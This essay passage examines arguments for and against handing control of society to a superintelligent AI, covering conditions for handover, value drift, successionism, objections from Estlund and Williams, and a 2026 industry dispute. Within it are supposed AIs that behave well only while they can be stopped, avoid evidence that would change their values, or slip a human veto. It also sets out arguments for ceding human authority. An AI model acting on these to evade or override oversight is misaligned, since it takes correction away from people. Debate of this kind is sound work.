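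But a failed handover could be much worse than nothing. If failure were as bad as success is good, at −100, a handover would need at least an even chance of success to be justified.

An example from the same essay suggests how an AI could fail that badly while trying to do good. Totalists think the best population is the one with the most total welfare, even if each life is barely worth living. On critical-level views, an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some threshold. If a critical-level view is right, an AI that settled on totalism might fill the galaxy with lives that make the world worse.

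### What an AI would have to show first

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose handing over to present systems, and sets six conditions:

- **Alignment.** There should be strong evidence that the AI has no hidden motives, either from consistently good behaviour when it could misbehave or from research that reveals its motives directly.
- **Philosophical aptitude.** It should want to find moral truths and should sometimes reach views that people don't hold. Professional philosophers could judge whether it surpasses the best humans.
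- **No lock-in.** It should be willing to change its values in response to new evidence.
- **Coherence.** It should have fairly consistent desires that change only for good reasons. Current models lack them.
- **Intelligence.** It should be capable enough for the decisions it receives, and vastly superior to us before it receives most of them.
- **Testing.** It should first do well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company.

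These conditions are demanding, but passing the last one would be limited evidence, because running a company differs from governing a civilisation. A company's owners, customers and courts can all stop it. An AI that behaved well while others could stop it might behave differently once nobody could, much as the game-playing agent looked competent until the researchers moved the coin.

A handover could also benefit whoever controls the AI. A company might build a system that talked about the good of all but favoured the company. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require AI systems from several developers to agree on a plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion.

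### Revising values without letting them drift

Two of the conditions seem to conflict, because coherence requires an AI's values to stay the same, while the ban on lock-in requires that they be able to change.

Suppose an AI sets a country's fishing quotas and at first gives no weight to the welfare of fish. It should give fish the same weight in a budget, a speech and a reply to an angry minister if it is to be coherent. It should also give them more weight if it gets good evidence that they feel pain, so that its initial values are not locked in. One system can do both, because the new evidence bears on whether fish suffer and the minister's anger does not.

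A harder conflict arises when the AI considers its own future. An agent that cares only about cheap fish has a reason to avoid evidence that would make it care about the fish themselves, since prices would then rise. It will stay open to revising its values only if it also has a stable concern for getting them right that outweighs its current view of fish. So Bentham's Bulldog's argument requires an AI that can change its conclusions while keeping a stable way of reaching them.

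The ban on lock-in also has an exception for an AI that has strong reason to think its values are correct. An overconfident AI could wrongly conclude that it meets this condition, so the safeguard depends on the AI knowing how far to trust its own judgement.

#### Telling the two apart

Researchers could try to distinguish revision from drift in several ways. For example, they could give the fishing AI a sound argument for weighting fish more heavily and, in separate runs, an equally long and fluent argument that rests on a fallacy. If the AI changed its view in 60 of 100 runs after the sound argument and 55 of 100 after the fallacious one, the quality of the argument would explain little of the change. If the figures were 60 and 10, it would explain most of it.

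They could also remove a reason for the change. If the AI changed its view because of a study and then learned that the scientists had invented their data, it should move back toward its earlier view. A system whose view had merely drifted would have no particular reason to do so.

An AI that was following reasons should also usually reach about the same conclusion when it gets the same ten arguments in a different order. A real change of values should affect the quotas as well as what the AI writes about fish in an essay.

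Current models would probably do poorly on the first test, since many change their moral answers when someone merely tells them that experts disagree. But all these tests require researchers to know which arguments are sound. Researchers may be able to judge this for evidence about fish, but with new moral arguments they again face the difficulty of grading philosophy that is better than our own.

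Graders could also be too cautious. Forethought's summary of an interview with Adelstein mentions the risk that selecting against conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre. If a developer in 1700 had trained an AI to avoid every startling moral conclusion, it might have trained away opposition to slavery. But keeping all such conclusions would leave a developer with no way to separate moral discoveries from drift in the AI's values.

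#### Whether drift is inevitable anyway

Bentham's Bulldog replies that values will change dramatically over long periods unless we lock them in, which would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. Otherwise, values will drift towards whatever spreads most efficiently. The far future will therefore look alien to us with or without handover, and it would be better for reflection to guide the changes.

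This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects handover because the distant future might not share our values, but it is less persuasive about the near future. When human values change over generations, the people affected can see the results and object. If an AI thought much faster than we do, its values might change as much in a week, and it might act on them before anyone could respond.

### Handing over control and replacing humanity

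Handover leaves people alive and, on most accounts, well looked after, whereas successionism is the view that AI may rightly replace humanity. The journalist Sigal Samuel reported on successionism for Vox in 2026. In *Handing over humanity*, an essay about San Francisco's AI community, Teslo (2026) says the view doesn't seem common there, but that some people she overheard would accept the disappearance of all humans if something better took their place. She also quotes the writer Ginevra Lily Davis, who describes humans as "an intermediary step" towards machine intelligence.

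The two views can overlap. Dan Faggella, a writer on AI, uses the term "worthy successor" for an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we should gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. In a footnote, Bentham's Bulldog prefers such a successor to what Faggella calls an "eternal hominid kingdom". But the essay proposes a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while AI directs the use of more distant resources. Bentham's Bulldog therefore agrees with Faggella that AI should steer most of the universe, but the compromise wouldn't require anyone to die.

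A successionist, who thinks it would be fine for AI to replace people, has to show that the replacement would be worth having for its own sake. The argument for handing over control doesn't need that premise. If patients would do better with an AI running their hospital, that is enough to show that it should run the hospital, but not that it would be fine for the patients to disappear. A machine with no experiences might make excellent decisions about patients and still be a poor replacement for them.

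In his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI a good successor if we would have reason to be happy about handing it the world even though it wasn't trying to do what we want. We might feel this way about some alien civilisation that evolved independently, and some AI systems could resemble one.

Christiano separates the question of whether an AI would be a good successor to humanity from whether it deserves moral concern. An AI might be able to suffer, which would make mistreating it wrong, and still want things that would make the future worthless. He worries that sympathy for AI systems could lead people to confuse the two questions. Someone who has become fond of a chatbot may have a reason to treat it kindly, but not to give it control of the future.

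Christiano's question also differs from the handover question because the AI he considers need not be better than us. If good successors were easy to build, they would offer a second-best outcome in case alignment proved too hard. Bentham's Bulldog, by contrast, makes alignment a condition of handing anything over.

### Knowing better and having authority

The philosopher David Estlund rejects the fifth premise. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. But he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a dietician may know what you should eat, but you don't have to obey her, and she has no right to force you to follow her advice.

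Estlund holds that nobody may rule by force without a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view. But reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. A Catholic and a utilitarian could both admire an AI's reasoning and its record in mathematics, and still disagree about whether it is an authority on euthanasia.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that we already hand power to elected representatives, that we don't let children vote, and that we don't think people who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments scientists develop. The comparison with representatives is the closest, but voters can remove a representative who governs badly, and Estlund objects to rule based on expertise alone.

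Another reply appeals to the number of beings affected. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion times more digital minds than humans. Even if there is only a one-in-a-million chance that that many digital minds will exist and that handover will make them better off, handover would on average benefit a billion of them for every human who lost a say.

We should be suspicious of a calculation that gives a huge answer even with such a tiny probability. A tyrant could use similar reasoning to justify almost any seizure of power, by pointing to a small chance of helping a quadrillion future beings. The calculation also leaves out the chance that handing over control makes those minds worse off. If that chance were also one in a million, and the harm as great as the benefit, the expected gain would be zero.

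A better reply is that digital minds, if they exist and have interests, may deserve political rights as we do. They could then outnumber human voters and make most decisions without anyone departing from liberal principles. Estlund's objection doesn't rule this out, but this argument doesn't depend on superior values, since foolish digital minds would have the same claim to a vote as wise ones. Giving digital minds the vote also creates a practical problem, because a party could win an election by running more copies of its supporters.

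Estlund's own work suggests a further reply. He describes a flight attendant who, after a crash, orders a passenger to help with the injured. Estlund thinks that because the passenger would be wrong to refuse her authority, he is under it whether or not he agrees. Someone could argue that we would likewise be wrong to refuse a wise AI's authority in a disaster that only it could manage.

This reply is somewhat persuasive in an emergency, because everyone on the plane has the same urgent aim and her authority ends when the injured are safe. Neither would be true of an AI that decided how humanity should use the next thousand years.

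People could also vote to hand over control in a referendum. The AI's authority would then come at least partly from their consent, and its good values would be a reason to vote yes. But people born later would have had no say in a single vote, which is one reason democracies hold elections repeatedly.

### Benevolent aliens and the human prejudice

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006) raises a different doubt. He imagines benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who learn our history and conclude that our faults are beyond reform, so this part of the universe will improve only if they remove us. Williams doubts that we should side with them, even if they have judged well by their own impartial standards.

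Williams thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything matters, so he isn't claiming that humans matter most to it. Humans matter to us, and we make all our moral judgments, including those about other animals, as humans. He thinks that once the aliens are preparing to remove us, the question is which side we are on.

Peter Singer answered that people ask the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to demand loyalty regardless of who is right. A racist could use it to defend favouring his own race. Williams had anticipated the comparison. He replied that racists usually feel obliged to offer a further reason, such as an invented difference in intelligence, whereas "she is a human being" already works as a reason for helping someone. This describes how people talk without showing that they should talk that way, and a defender of animals would say that "it is in pain" works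 as a reason too.

The thought experiment bears more directly on successionism than on handover, because the AI that Bentham's Bulldog describes would not remove anyone. A weaker version still applies to handover. Suppose the aliens let us live comfortably but make every important decision, and direct our civilisation towards ends we don't care about. We might object even if we couldn't fault their reasoning.

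Bentham's Bulldog considers people in roughly this position, such as an environmentalist who cares about forests and not about whatever turns out to be objectively best. If an AI discovered that other things mattered more, she might have no wish to follow it. Bentham's Bulldog compares her to someone about to drink from a glass without knowing it is poisoned. He would put it down if he knew, so he already has a reason not to drink. Similarly, if we would care about the moral truth after reflecting well, we have a reason to pursue it now.

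The comparison works because the drinker wants to stay alive, and the new information helps him do that. Williams argued elsewhere that a person has a reason to do something only if they could arrive at it by sound deliberation from what they already care about. The environmentalist might not be able to get from caring about forests to caring about, say, a galaxy full of happy digital minds. If Williams is right, an AI couldn't assume that its moral discoveries gave her a reason to welcome its rule. A moral realist can answer that some things are worth caring about whether or not she could come to care about them.

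### The dispute of autumn 2026

AI companies argued publicly about these questions in the autumn of 2026. In October, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told a Harvard audience that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said the consensus was that this was inevitable, not that it was good. He called himself firmly opposed to giving up human primacy.

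Ball's evidence against inevitability is that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers in the consensus would have predicted from its abilities. Unemployment, for instance, is lower than they would have expected. He admitted that he could be wrong, and that many basic tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned if companies run by AI began to beat human competitors. A version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), was published on OpenAI's website in November, with a note that the views were his own.

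Teslo's essay, also from November, describes the same resignation. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world and when most of humanity would have consented to it. She also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who says that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and ours. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned.

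The Axios article *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision* (Mills, November 25, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including a suggestion that AI systems might one day distribute economic resources. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

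Amodei responded the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei said AI should be subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he would reject even if it made decisions more efficiently. This is close to Estlund's position because it separates legitimacy from the quality of decisions.

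Other executives had already spoken against handover. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) quotes Meta's Alexandr Wang, who wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's Sam Altman said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people lost all control of the future in exchange. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of using such phrases for commercial and political advantage while building much the same products. These companies compete with one another, so their leaders' statements are weak evidence of what they would do.

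Observers disagree about whether Amodei was sincere in denying that he supports handover. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer that Amodei supports handover from his writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that could replace people, so governing those machines democratically afterwards would not be enough.

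In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that most opponents of handover have no alternative. He argues that they want both superintelligence and human control, but that the arrangements they suggest would either be worse than handover or fail to last. The only alternative he considers no worse is not building superintelligent AI. He discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal to monitor AI systems closely and use aligned ones to hold back the others. Even that would require a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

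The complaint is fair against anyone who promises both superintelligence and human control without explaining how both are possible, but it doesn't make handing over control legitimate. Mowshowitz accepts that if every way of running a superintelligent AI is bad, that is also a reason to delay building one.

### Delegating a task and ceding authority

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as handing over a decision. Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mowshowitz made a similar point about using Claude to write code, which involves letting it make many decisions for him.

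When people delegate a task, they choose the aim, can check the result, and can take the task back. A hospital that uses AI to schedule operations has delegated that task, even if no manager reviews the daily list. The hospital would cede authority if the AI could also decide which patients deserved treatment and nobody could overrule it.

Some of Amodei's earlier remarks concern delegating to AI. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said that people would want AI to take over where lives and safety are at stake, which could mean letting a machine drive an ambulance. He has also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases, even if they decide worse. He came closer to describing AI authority when he suggested that AI might distribute resources according to what it thinks sensible to reward, although he added that its judgments might derive from human values.

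Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping a human veto by comparing it to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The beginner would certainly make Carlsen play worse, but both of them want to win, and the rules define winning. In government, people also disagree about what to aim for, and a veto lets them reject a plan that has the wrong aim, even if it would achieve that aim very well.

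A society could also cede authority without deciding to. Suppose a government uses AI to draft its budgets, then to answer questions about the drafts, then to check whether last year's budget worked. Each step delegates a task, but after twenty years ministers might still sign every budget while having no independent way to judge one and no staff who could write one.

Bentham's Bulldog would like handover to be reversible early on through a legal process such as a constitutional convention. Adelstein's interview also discusses the alternative of binding ourselves to the AI's decisions, as Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast. Bentham's Bulldog thinks leaving power with humans isn't obviously less risky than giving it to an AI that might return it, because humans have also locked in bad institutions for long periods.

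Taking power back from a superintelligence would be harder than taking it back from a government. Bentham's Bulldog says that full handover would eventually require giving AI systems control of the legal system. The AI would then interpret the law that allowed people to dismiss it. If its respect for that law weakened as its values changed, a vote to end the handover might have no effect. People would also still need to know how to govern, so they would have to keep running some hospitals, courts and budgets themselves, even while the AI did it better.
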